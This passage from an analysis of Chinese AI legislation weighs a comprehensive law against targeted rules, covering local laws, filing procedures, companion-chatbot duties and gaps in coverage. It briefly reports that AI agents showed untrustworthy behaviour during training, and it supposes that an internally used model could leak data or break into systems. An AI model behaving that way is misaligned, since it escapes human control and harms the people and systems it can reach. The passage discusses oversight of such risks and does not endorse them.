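However, China founded the organization without an AI law, which suggests that its influence does not depend on having one. Dai spoke of a body of laws and a governance framework, which several statutes could provide. Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice called for AI legislation and for aligning with demanding international trade rules, according to Beijing News. Such alignment would mean adopting foreign standards as well as exporting Chinese ones.

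Influence abroad is a stronger argument for a single law than most of the others, because a foreign ministry can translate and adapt one statute far more easily than many departmental rules. It is uncertain whether many governments would want to do so.

### Problems that overlap

Ma Yide, an NPC deputy and law professor, praised China's laws on data security and personal information in 2025 but told Cao that digital legislation was not systematic enough. Ma said that data, personal information and AI are connected and "cannot be addressed in isolation".

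Wu Xuan, a legal scholar at Shanghai Normal University, found that personal information rights and intellectual property rights often overlap in the same training data. A photograph of someone's face, for instance, may involve both the photographer's copyright and the subject's personal information. If lawmakers relax one law for AI training but not the other, a developer may still be unable to use the picture.

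A comprehensive law could define terms such as "developer" and "provider" once and make the separate rules fit together. This is probably the best argument for a single statute, because it also answers many of the objections above. China could instead revise the Copyright Law, merge two reviews, issue court guidance and update the traffic law. Each step might work, but different bodies would carry them out on different schedules and might define the same terms differently.

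Ma, however, proposed only a thorough study and a special legislative work plan for digital matters. A good plan could coordinate several laws without merging them. Li Xueyao, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, would also work mainly through existing branches of law, revising them repeatedly as problems appear. Liu Yanhong of China University of Political Science and Law told Procuratorate Daily that a unified law would not suit the speed of AI development in China, but that scattered legislation could not manage the risks systematically. Liu agrees with much of Ma's diagnosis but wants "coordinated" legislation rather than a single statute.

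## The case for small, targeted rules first

Most people who argue for targeted rules want China to write narrow rules now, learn from them and decide later what belongs in a comprehensive AI law. Zhi Zhenfeng told Legal Daily that China should legislate first where the need is urgent or the subject is ready for legislation, then keep improving those laws. Yao Xu, secretary-general of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, is more sceptical of a comprehensive law. In an interview the university published in May 2026, Yao called an all-encompassing law "by no means the best path" and wanted quick adjustments to existing rules instead.

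Some scholars support both a comprehensive AI law and starting with small, targeted rules. Zhang Linghan presented a scholars' draft of an AI law in 2024 and also defends the gradual approach. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang (2026) describes small, fast rules as part of a transition to a more comprehensive framework with higher legal rank.

The legislature's staff may also prefer to start with small, targeted rules. Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, favours a "tailored approach", according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026). But Wang's article grew out of a 2024 speech, so it is weak evidence of what the commission plans now.

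### The "small incision"

"Small incision" (小切口) legislation deals with only one specific problem. "Small, fast, flexible" (小快灵) legislation is short, quick to write and easy to revise. Vice Minister Wu Zeng praised both methods at the May briefing. The examples in CCTV's report include an amendment to the Food Safety Law and State Council regulations on international shipping and on intellectual property disputes with foreign parties. None of these concerns AI, but the Food Safety Law amendment shows that a narrow rule can have the full rank of a law.

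Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026), a guide for businesses, applies the term "small-incision" to AI as well. The method usually starts when a technology causes a visible problem. Regulators then write a rule for the services that use it, relying on existing cybersecurity and data laws, and reuse the parts that work in the next rule. Zhang gives the example of labels on AI-generated content, which regulators first required in a 2022 rule on deepfakes and similar content. In 2025, they expanded the requirement into separate measures with national standards.

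Supporters also say that narrow rules are easier to correct. Wu said the government had recently checked all of its more than 600 administrative regulations, and had amended 58 laws and regulations and repealed 28 in seven batches. China can revise many texts at once, but Wu linked these changes to government reorganisation and the business environment, and did not say that anyone had measured how the old rules worked.

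### Technology that outruns a statute

AI products change within months, and a law usually takes longer than that to pass. A bill's three readings alone usually take more than the four months in which the CAC's rules on companion chatbots went from draft to final version. The CAC published the draft on 27 December 2025, according to Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, and Zhang was already describing the final version by the end of April 2026.

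Yao also draws a warning from data protection. After 2016, many countries modeled their laws on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and took three or four years to write them. By then, Yao says, the EU had begun to see problems in the original, but the other countries' laws had already taken shape and were hard to change. A Chinese AI law could similarly lock in an idea that its inventors were about to give up.

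The best reply is that waiting has risks too. Several experts raised the Collingridge dilemma, a problem from the philosophy of technology, in interviews with Procuratorate Daily. A new technology is easy to control early on, when nobody can foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, the technology has spread and is hard to control. The dilemma doesn't determine the right time to legislate, but it means that a government can't simply wait until it knows enough.

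In September 2026 Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, called for faster work on a "basic law" on AI, according to China Science Daily's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026). His reason is that AI now acts in the real world as well as processing information. He wants rules on how AI agents identify themselves, who authorises them, what records they leave and how people control them. Agents can shop, trade and manage files, so separate rules for each industry would repeat many of these requirements.

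A statute could also set duties without describing the technology in detail and let ministries update the technical requirements, as broad Chinese laws often do. The rapid pace of change in AI is therefore a good argument against a detailed law but a much weaker one against a short framework.

### One law for very different uses

Zhi's other main objection is that AI does very different jobs in different industries. A law that tries to cover them all may end up as a set of vague principles, while a targeted rule can be exact. China's 2025 rule on facial recognition, for example, sets a threshold that a general AI law would be unlikely to include. Anyone who stores the facial data of more than 100,000 people must register with the local internet regulator.

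Sun Xiaoxia, a law professor at Zhejiang University, worries more about a law that is too strict across the board. Sun (2026) argues in *中国人工智能立法* that people often imagine bias, job losses, privacy leaks and superintelligence arriving together. But that combination is less likely than any one of the risks. Regulators who prepare for all of them at once will probably restrict simple systems too much.

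Sun would instead compare what a system can do (能) with how well it understands and judges (智), and then ask whether both suit the task. Software that transcribes speech needs little judgement. A system that diagnoses patients needs a lot, and it must be able to explain its conclusions. Sun sorts uses into four groups:

- In justice and education, human judgement comes before efficiency.
- In medicine, driving and military uses, both ability and judgement must meet hard safety standards.
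- In finance and public administration, fairness and proper procedure come first.
- In media and industry, efficiency may come first, as long as firms respect copyright, truthfulness and workers' rights.

However, this argument is about what a law should contain, and Sun expects China to have one. A single statute could contain all four groups. Yao opposes an all-encompassing law but also thinks China could try the EU's method of sorting AI systems by risk.

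Separate rules also leave gaps. Li Shiliang, the NPC deputy from Sichuan, told the Chinese-language Global Times (环球时报) that present rules mostly respond to single "points" and that China still lacked a general law above them. Zhi expects such a law eventually, so the two disagree mainly about whether lawmakers know enough to write it now.

### The race with American firms

Supporters of targeted rules also fear that a broad law would slow Chinese firms while their American rivals face fewer limits. Yao points to the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which aims to win the AI race and would stop US states from regulating AI development. Chinese leaders also see AI as a contest. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in China's new five-year plan, up from six in the previous one. The plan refers to winning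 the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition.

US export controls also put Chinese firms at a disadvantage by limiting their access to advanced chips. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the same forum that the plan tries to get more out of the hardware China already has. Firms short of computing power have good reason to object to extra tests and paperwork.

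Yao cites Europe as a warning, saying the EU fell behind in the digital economy from the moment its data protection rules took effect. But regulation alone evidently does not decide which economies lead. Yao notes that Europe had other weaknesses, including a lack of resources and poor integration, and that America's internet and AI industries grew fastest under Democratic administrations, even though these favoured tougher regulation of big companies.

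Targeted rules can also burden companies. According to figures Yao cites, nearly 800 models had completed the filing that the generative AI measures require. Yao thinks reforming that process is worth discussing. The number of filings suggests that the present rules have not kept many models off the market, but it doesn't measure delays or costs. A comprehensive law that merged overlapping reviews could reduce companies' compliance work.

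American companies do not always go faster either. Procuratorate Daily reports that OpenAI decided in August 2026 to slow the expansion of its models because of growing risks. The competition argument is strongest against a law that adds new approvals before release, and has little force against one that mainly settles who is responsible for what.

### When to wait and when to go first

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, discusses when the state should wait to regulate. In the DigiChina forum, she explains two methods named in the five-year plan. Under "trigger-based regulation", the state lets a technology develop and steps in quickly once concrete risks appear. Under "sandbox regulation", it lets companies test a product within set limits before general rules exist.

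She argues that tolerance of the first kind was central to the early growth of China's internet economy, and that regulators now treat generative AI similarly. The history gives her argument some support, but the effect of light rules is hard to separate from that of a huge home market. Tolerance also meant that regulators often didn't act until problems were large and politically sensitive, and the sharp turn in the last crackdown on technology companies frightened investors and entrepreneurs. A firm might well prefer modest duties from the start to years of freedom followed by a sudden campaign.

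Waiting for a trigger works best when harm builds up slowly and can be repaired. It suits misleading recommendations better than rare disasters, because the first visible case may already do too much harm. Outlook magazine noted in October 2026 that the industry had recently disclosed untrustworthy behaviour by AI agents during training, which made it more urgent to keep AI under human control.

Driverless cars need the opposite treatment. A company can release a chatbot without a special law, but traffic law assumes that a car has a human driver. Angela Zhang says that without new rules, the technology stays in the laboratory. Chinese regulators therefore opened test zones, approved pilot programmes and gradually added rules on liability, insurance and technical standards. By the time of the forum in March 2026, robotaxis operated in more than 20 Chinese cities, while the United States allowed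 commercial services in six.

The comparison counts cities and leaves out trips, accidents and the quality of service. She attributes China's speed mainly to a political system that can align legislation, permits and local trials once it declares a sector strategic. She also accepts that slower, more decentralised systems may protect safety and individual liberty better.

Local governments continue to add rules on intelligent connected vehicles. Chongqing passed a 47-article regulation on 23 September 2026, and it took effect on 1 November, according to 上游新闻's *《重庆市智能网联汽车发展促进条例》11月1日起施行* (2026). The regulation covers infrastructure, commercial use and safety, and its drafters took account of the city's mountainous terrain.

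Sandboxes are now spreading to other kinds of AI. Draft laws in Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow limited trials of new products whose risks are still uncertain. Limits are much harder to set for a general-purpose model than for a car, which can stay inside one district, because anyone may put the model to a new use online.

### City and provincial AI laws

Supporters of small, targeted rules see local AI laws as their main experiment. He Jie, a national political adviser, told the Global Times (环球时报) that localities could legislate first and the country could then draw on their experience. He pointed to Shenzhen's 2022 AI industry regulation. Shanghai passed one the same year.

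Large language models were not yet widely known at the time. Wen Yuheng of China University of Political Science and Law told Outlook that the aim was to help the industry get established. Shenzhen legally required the government to publish lists of tasks for which AI was wanted, and it promoted AI in city offices and courts. The two regulations also sorted AI by risk. High-risk uses needed an assessment beforehand. For other uses, companies had to disclose information in advance, and regulators intervened afterwards if necessary.

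A second wave of local AI laws came in 2026. Suzhou's law, the first in Jiangsu province, took effect on 1 December, according to TMTPost's *江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规在苏州出台* (2026). The province is working on its own law and plans a final vote in early 2027, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *事关江苏人工智能产业发展，省人大常委会征集意见建议* (2026). Guangzhou planned a third review and a vote for October 2026, according to Guangzhou Daily's *广州拟立法促进人工智能发展* (2026).

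The next table shows what each text adds, based on Outlook's survey and four local reports: Yangcheng Evening News' *广州拟为人工智能立法* (2026) for Guangzhou, Yangtse Evening Post's *《南京市人工智能产业发展和创新应用促进条例（草案）》进入审议* (2026) for Nanjing, Xiamen Daily's *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审* (2026) for Xiamen, and 每日商报's *首次将"开源开放"设为独立章节* (2026) for Hangzhou.

| Place | Latest reported stage | What the text adds |
|---|---|---|
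| Suzhou (Jiangsu) | In force since 1 December | Coordinated supply of data, computing power and electricity; wider use of AI in factories, hospitals and schools |
| Guangzhou (Guangdong) | Third review and vote planned for October | A city computing platform; a centre to help firms file models; a ban on self-driving or medical AI without a way to intervene safely |
| Jiangsu province | First review in July | A duty to explain, on request, automated decisions in government, health care, finance and justice |
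| Nanjing (Jiangsu) | First review in June | Government purchases of new AI products; commercial self-driving trials; help after a business fails |
| Wuxi (Jiangsu) | First review by October | Duties for generative AI providers to block illegal content and prepare for emergencies |
| Xiamen (Fujian) | First review in August | "AI commissioners" who advise government offices and business parks on how to use AI |
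| Hangzhou (Zhejiang) | Public comment in August | A chapter on open-source AI; transparency when AI helps make public decisions; protection against layoffs that use AI as a pretext |
| Guangdong province | Public comment by September | Support for the "token economy", in which firms buy and sell AI services by the amount of text processed |

Most of these texts are still laws that promote the industry. They offer land, money, data and customers, and several also support "one-person companies", whose founders use AI to do work that once needed a staff. But they contain more binding safety duties than in 2022, many of which repeat national requirements such as model assessments, ethics reviews and labels.

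The new protections for workers go further than most existing AI rules. Nanjing and Hangzhou would both require labour officials to monitor AI's effects on jobs. Hangzhou would also guard against employers using AI as an excuse to avoid their duties under labour law. Dong Yulan, who heads the AI division of the city's development and reform commission, told Outlook that technical progress should not harm workers.

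### What a city cannot decide

Local lawmakers have to work within national law. Experts and local officials told Outlook that liability, citizens' rights, international rules and problems that cross regional borders all need national legislation. For example, a city can pay for computing power but has no authority to change the basic rules on who compensates a patient after an AI system gives a wrong diagnosis.

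Hangzhou's draft comes close to this limit. It would "moderately" widen the fair use of copyrighted works as training data, as long as the owners' lawful rights remain protected. The Copyright Law is a national statute, so a city cannot add an exception to it. The clause could probably do little more than guide the city's own regulators. The draft's proposed liability exemption for some open-source data faces the same problem.

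Shenzhen and Xiamen have more freedom because they are special economic zones. Under the Legislation Law, they may adapt national laws to local needs within the authority the legislature has given them. But these changes apply only inside the zone, so they help little with an online service that has users across China. Jiangsu's duty to explain decisions raises a similar problem, since a lender in Beijing may use one algorithm for borrowers in every province.

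### Few measured results

Shenzhen has come closest to checking what its AI law achieved. The city's legislature inspected how officials carried out the regulation and found that some offices were better at announcing uses for AI than at putting them into practice. It recommended changes, which the city included in later policies. Gradual lawmaking should work this way, but the inspection covered the promotion of AI more than its safety. An official told Outlook that AI had brought clear benefits in public services and the courts, but gave no figures.

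A university team has tried to measure the effect of one national rule, the 2025 labelling measures. According to Procuratorate Daily, the team found that users' wariness of content from unknown sources rose by nearly 40%. In one cross-border fake news case, tracing those responsible took 12 hours instead of the usual 72. These results are encouraging but come from one sample survey and one case.

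The local laws will be hard to evaluate because they are so similar. If every city adopts much the same safety rules, nobody can learn which version works best. Wen sees the similarity as a sign of consensus, which lawmakers in Beijing could reasonably use as a starting point.

Economic growth alone won't show what city AI laws add. Nanjing's AI-related industries had already passed 300 billion yuan, and Xiamen's core AI industry 55 billion, before either city had such a law. Researchers would have to compare these cities with similar ones that have no AI law, and count accidents and complaints as well as sales.

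## Whether present rules already cover the field

China's national rules already apply to almost every AI service offered to the public, and many services fall under three or four of them. The rules cover much less of what companies do with AI before or without a public launch. The dispute over coverage is therefore partly about how much the overlap costs companies, and partly about whether AI that the public never sees needs its own rules.

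### The rules in force and in draft

The table lists the main national rules in date order.

| Rule and status | What triggers it | Rank and regulators | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022 | Using algorithms to choose or rank what people in China see online | Departmental rule; CAC with the industry, police and market regulators | Warnings, then fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
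| Deep synthesis, in force since January 2023 | Using AI to generate or alter text, sound, images or virtual people online | Departmental rule; CAC, industry ministry and police | Those in existing laws and regulations |
| Generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Offering AI-generated content to the public in China | Departmental rule; seven agencies led by the CAC | Those in existing laws; otherwise warnings and suspension of the service |
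| Labelling, in force since September 2025 | Generating or spreading AI-made content online | Official document ranking below a departmental rule; CAC and three other agencies | Those in existing laws and rules |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, in force since January 2026 | Nothing a company does; the article addresses the state | Law | None of its own |
| Human-like interaction, in force since 15 July 2026 | Offering the public continuing emotional contact with an AI that imitates a person | Departmental rule; five agencies led by the CAC | Suspension of the service and fines of up to 200,000 yuan |
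| Cyberbullying law, draft of 29 July 2026 | Bullying people online, with or without AI | Law, if passed; the CAC published the draft | Fines of up to 10 million yuan, closure or loss of licence |

Regulators wrote most of these rules in response to a new kind of product, such as the personalised feed in 2022. The algorithm provisions require companies to let users switch off personal recommendations and to explain the basic logic behind them, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun. The provisions also bar shops from using a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices.

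The next rules, the deep synthesis provisions (2022), dealt with deepfakes. They apply to anyone who uses such technology to provide an online information service in China, and to the firms that supply the technology. A service must label face swaps and synthetic voices that could mislead people. If it lets users edit someone's face or voice, it needs that person's separate consent.

The generative AI measures followed the arrival of chatbots. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, deal with illegal output and retrain the model to prevent more of it. The measures (2023) also require steps against discrimination at every stage, from designing the algorithm to providing the service.

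A chatbot that writes text falls under all three of these rules. The algorithm provisions list content generation among their five types of algorithm, the deep synthesis provisions cover text generation, and the generative AI measures cover nearly everything a public chatbot does. Much of the duplication in today's system exists because regulators added each new rule without withdrawing the older ones.

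The labelling measures require a visible or audible mark on AI-made content and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider and the item. They also apply to others, such as app stores, which must check when reviewing a new app whether it generates content and labels it properly. A mandatory national standard sets out the details.

Labelling is also one of the two main drivers of stricter enforcement this year, along with new sector-specific rules, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026) records that regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content in the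 first phase of a wider campaign against the misuse of AI. These totals show that officials use their powers, but not how serious the violations were.

The Cybersecurity Law is the only statute on the list already in force, and its AI article is very general. The state promises to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and supervision. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argues that the article puts into statute what earlier rules had established piecemeal (Zou, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law in Cybersecurity*, 2026). The article gives companies no new duty, but in practice it strengthens the legal basis that departmental rules need.

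In spring 2026 ten agencies issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI research and development. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies fall within their scope. Three kinds of project need a further review by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's emotions or health
- models that can steer public opinion
- highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety is at stake

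The measures on human-like interaction, which cover companion chatbots, became narrower during drafting. The CAC's draft of December 2025 applied to any AI that imitated a human personality and interacted emotionally with users. The final text requires the emotional interaction to be "continuing" and excludes customer service, question answering, office assistants, education and research where there is no such interaction. An airline's customer service chatbot with a friendly persona might have fallen under the draft, but the final measures do not cover it.

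For AI agents, China has relied mainly on softer measures. Sun (2026), in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, mentions implementation guidelines on agents from May 2026. In July, Baidu and other companies signed a pact on agents and personal information, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a "self-discipline convention" in November with eight commitments on matters such as security and compatibility (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026). Two days later, China News Service reported that the industry ministry also wants stricter management of telecoms network access for devices with built-in agents.

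The draft cyberbullying law would go much further than the CAC can on its own authority. Platforms would have to verify users' identities, trace and report the risk of AI-generated abuse, and remove and block such abuse, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). The maximum fine of 10 million yuan (about US$1.4 million) is 50 times the maximum in the measures on human-like interaction. Public comment closed on 28 August. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan listed online abuse and AI next to each other at the end, as subjects without bill titles, but only online abuse had a published draft within three months.

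Several other drafts would also affect AI companies:

- The CAC's April 2026 draft on digital humans, such as virtual presenters and AI actors, would require the words "digital human" on screen the whole time. If real people withdraw consent to the use of their likeness, the provider would have to delete the digital version.
- A second draft revising the State Council's measures on internet information services (July 2026) would put the CAC in charge of online content, the telecoms regulator in charge of market access and the police in charge of cybercrime.
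- A draft law on preventing cybercrime went out for public comment in January, according to Merits & Tree's January issue.
- The National Data Administration published a draft opinion on data for AI on 26 November. Its twelve measures would apply data property rights to training data and encourage companies to pay for data, Xinhua reported.

Some lawyers already see the present rules as a system. Duan, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), also of Han Kun, describe this spring's rules as connected layers, with ethics review at the base and separate rules above it for emotional interaction, virtual figures and robots. Chambers wrote around the turn of the year that the foundations had largely taken shape. This is a reasonable description for services sold to the public, but it is less informative about how well the layers fit together for a company that has to comply with all of them.

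### How filing and assessment work

China has two national filings and a simpler local registration for AI products, though companies often speak of "filing" as if it were one procedure.

The 2022 provisions introduced algorithm filing, in which a company describes its algorithm to the regulator and updates the record when the algorithm changes. Generative AI filing comes from the 2023 measures and covers a whole service, including its training data and output. A company that builds its service on somebody else's filed model only has to register with the local CAC office.

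For a generative AI service, the main steps are as follows:

1. The company checks whether it has to file. It does if it serves the public in China and the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which means roughly that it could spread opinions or move people to act together.
2. It carries out a security assessment of its training data, its safeguards and the model's answers.
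3. It applies through its local CAC office. The national CAC completes the filing if the company runs its own model. If the service calls a filed model, the local office registers it.
4. After launch, the company displays the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product page.

A technical document that China's information security standards committee issued in 2024 shows what the tests are like. Assessors check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They then sample the model's answers to a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of harmless ones. These tests mostly concern the model's output, such as whether it is illegal, discriminatory or false.

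A filing is formally a record, not a licence. For a companion app, the difference is small in practice because an app store must check the app's filing and security assessment before listing it.

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps or functions, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, as MLex reported in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings rose by two thirds in ten months, and registrations more than doubled. Much of the growth seems to come from companies that build on existing models and use the lighter registration procedure.

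Beijing alone had 325 of the filed services in late October, according to 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). City officials said in February that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). That is a real delay for a start-up, but hardly a ban. The official figures omit companies that gave up or failed, so nobody outside the regulator can tell how strict the process is.

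### One firm, one companion chatbot

Suppose a small firm in Beijing wants to launch an app in which adults talk to an invented friend. The character speaks in a synthetic voice, remembers earlier conversations and offers comfort. The firm uses another company's filed model. The next table lists the firm's main duties and the rules they come from.

| What the firm has to do | Rules that require it | Where the duty repeats |
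|---|---|---|
| Register the app as a generative AI service | Generative AI | No repeat; with its own model, the firm would need a full filing |
| File the algorithm | Recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, human-like interaction | Three rules, but one filing procedure |
| Assess the service's security | All four of the rules above | Similar questions about data and safeguards, with extra ones about emotional harm |
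| Review the ethics of the project | Ethics review, human-like interaction | Partly settled: a filing that included ethics review can replace the outside experts' review |
| Label AI content | Deep synthesis, labelling, human-like interaction | Several notices to the same user |
| Check training data, if it trains or adapts a model | Generative AI, human-like interaction | Both require lawful sources |
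| Handle complaints | Generative AI, human-like interaction | One complaints office could serve both |
| Protect minors | Recommendation algorithms, human-like interaction | Both require a minors' mode, but the newer rule adds much more |

The assessment is the heaviest task. Under the measures on human-like interaction (2026), the firm must report to the provincial CAC office on its safeguards, training data, complaints and protection for minors and older people. It must also show how it recognises and responds to a user in crisis. It must do a new assessment if new technology changes the service substantially, if a security risk appears, or once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Each year, the provincial office reviews the reports and regulators separately check the algorithm filing.

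The measures do not specify whether an assessment made under an older rule counts towards the new one. The firm could probably reuse much of the material on data and filtering, but would have to add evidence on emotional dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) advises firms that already comply with the earlier rules to look for gaps, and stresses that the new measures add to those rules without replacing them.

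The app could also need several labels. It must make clear that the user is talking to an AI. A cloned voice needs its own label if it could mislead people, and audio files need hidden metadata. The product page must name the model. If the firm later gave the friend an animated face, the draft on digital humans would also require a permanent on-screen notice.

Once the app is running, the firm has duties that no earlier AI rule set out in such detail:

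- It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and show a prominent notice if someone seems to be growing dependent.
- If a user clearly threatens suicide or is suffering a serious financial loss, it must offer help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- It may not offer a virtual partner or relative to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service.
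- It must let users leave at once and copy or delete their chats. It needs separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information from those chats.

If the firm ignores an order to correct a violation, it faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan (about US$28,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. Both maximums are trivial for a large company, but they match the State Council's ceilings for fines in departmental rules, so the drafters could not set higher ones without special approval.

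Regulators may also order the service to stop, which would harm the firm far more than a fine. This power is somewhat hard to reconcile with the limits on departmental rules, which cannot create closure as a new penalty. Officials may treat the stop order as an order to correct a violation, or rely on an existing law. Existing laws also take priority over the measures' own fines. If the firm leaked its users' chats, for example, the Personal Information Protection Law would allow a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The measures' low maximum fine is therefore a problem mainly for the newer duties, such as preventing dependence.

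Large companies took the measures seriously despite the small fines. ByteDance and Alibaba switched off user-made agents in Doubao and Qwen by the day the measures took effect, and Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Tencent's users protested about losing their chat histories. Doubao's only stated reason was "product adjustments", but the timing suggests that the measures were the cause. Only one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was a human-like service.

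This can mean that the rule works, is too burdensome, or both. Chen Liang, who heads an AI law school in Chongqing, told Economic Information Daily (2026) that the measures discourage companies from making products as addictive as possible. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute wanted more detailed supervision and better coordination between agencies.

Dong and Wang (2026) point out in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures do not make clear enough who counts as the provider. Our firm would face this problem immediately, because it runs the app but another company trained the model and can change how it behaves. Dong and Wang would give direct and indirect providers different duties. They would also consider users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection, since a depressed adult may be at greater risk than a healthy teenager.

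### What the rules leave out

Most of the binding rules apply only once a company offers something to the public. The generative AI measures expressly exclude companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. Latham & Watkins think the measures on human-like interaction would probably also exclude internal use and research.

A company can therefore use a model to rank job applicants or write its software without filing the model. General laws still apply to the company. The Personal Information Protection Law, for instance, lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them, and refuse decisions made by automation alone. Ethics review can also cover research inside a company, but the company's own committee does the first review, and a regulator may never test the model.

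The exclusion made sense when the main worry was what chatbots told the public. It is harder to defend for the most capable models, because a developer may use them internally for months before releasing them. During that time, a model with access to the company's code and computers could leak data or break into other systems, even though it has no public users.

The gap is even larger for training. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to report a very large training run, to test for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to make weapons, or to stop if a test goes badly. The rules on training data deal with legality, quality and content, so a model could meet all of them and still be dangerous. Ethics review might catch some projects, but its three high-risk categories depend on what a system is for, and developers often cannot predict what a general-purpose model will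 be able to do.

The CAC's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, extends to agents and open-source models, according to Mills. Mills describes the framework as mandatory, but earlier editions were guidance. A framework of this kind cannot create penalties, so a developer in a hurry could ignore it, though it may well influence careful companies and later standards.

Existing rules only partly cover AI agents. If an agent writes an email, the generative AI measures apply to the text, but they give much less guidance on whether the agent may send the email, what it may buy or whose permission it needs. The measures on human-like interaction exclude ordinary office assistants, and the voluntary pacts bind only those who sign them.

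The rules also leave compensation mostly open. A regulator can fine our firm for encouraging dependence, but the fine doesn't repay a user who spent all their savings on gifts for a virtual friend. The user would have to sue under general civil law, and the Supreme People's Court's guidance of September 2026 now helps judges decide such cases. The National Data Administration's draft would let a company cite the "reasonable and necessary measures" it took as grounds for reducing or removing its liability, Yicai reports. But an agency's opinion cannot change the basic rules of civil liability, so courts might give the clause little weight.

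### What one law would change for the firm

A comprehensive AI law could make the firm's launch simpler. It could require regulators to accept a single assessment, with extra questions for companion services. It could also make the company that trained the model responsible for testing it, and the firm responsible for the character, the age checks and the response to a crisis. But a law that added a new AI filing and left the old ones in place would make the launch more complicated.

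Agencies can also reduce duplication themselves. The ethics measures, for example, waive the outside experts' review for services that have already gone through it. The CAC could similarly announce that one security assessment is enough for all four of its rules. For our firm, then, the case for a statute rests less on reducing paperwork than on setting much higher fines for new harms or changing who pays compensation, which agencies cannot do.

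A law would change more for the developer of the underlying model. It could extend safety duties to training and internal use, with serious penalties, and would give those duties a firmer legal basis than the present measures, which regulators designed around services offered to the public. The State Council could do part of this by administrative regulation.

Much of the firm's daily work would stay the same. It would still need consent to use personal information and a licence for copyrighted material, unless lawmakers also changed the laws that require them. The two-hour reminder, the minors' mode and the emergency contact would most likely remain in the CAC's measures, where officials can adjust them as they learn how people use companion apps.

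## Whether courts can fill the gaps

For several years, Chinese judges have decided compensation claims over AI by applying the Civil Code, the Copyright Law and other general statutes. The better they can do this, the less China needs a comprehensive AI law to settle who pays.

### What the court promised and what followed

Liu Guixiang of the Supreme People's Court said at the 27 May briefing that the courts would research and write new judicial rules for emerging industries between 2026 and 2030. According to Xinhua, Liu named data rights, data transactions and AI-generated content as areas that needed better standards. He linked this work to the government's wish to treat data as a "factor of production", an economic input like land or labour.

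China's top court set up a drafting group on AI in 2025. In March 2026, Li Jian, who heads its intellectual property division, said that guidance on AI disputes was on the way and recommended a cautious, case-by-case approach (MLex, *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes*). In April, the court's vice-president, Tao Kaiyuan, stressed the growing number of disputes over data (Cao, 2026, *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*).

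The result was the Supreme People's Court's guidance of 7 September, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). It covers the general principles of liability as well as deepfakes, the use of personal information in training, unfair algorithmic pricing, self-driving cars, open-source software, patents and evidence.

Later in September the court published nine model cases on unfair competition, some of them about AI-generated content, according to MLex's *China courts clarify unfair-competition risks for AI, digital conduct* (2026). In November it consulted lawyers, scholars and NPC deputies on separate draft guidance for judges who use AI, Legal Daily reported. The draft has little to do with liability for harm caused by AI. Some lower courts are testing AI for judges' use. The court does not seem to have issued a judicial interpretation specifically on AI or data by early December.

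### How far each tool binds

The September guidance is a policy document, which ranks below a judicial interpretation. Sarah Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that such documents create no new law but carry significant authority in practice.

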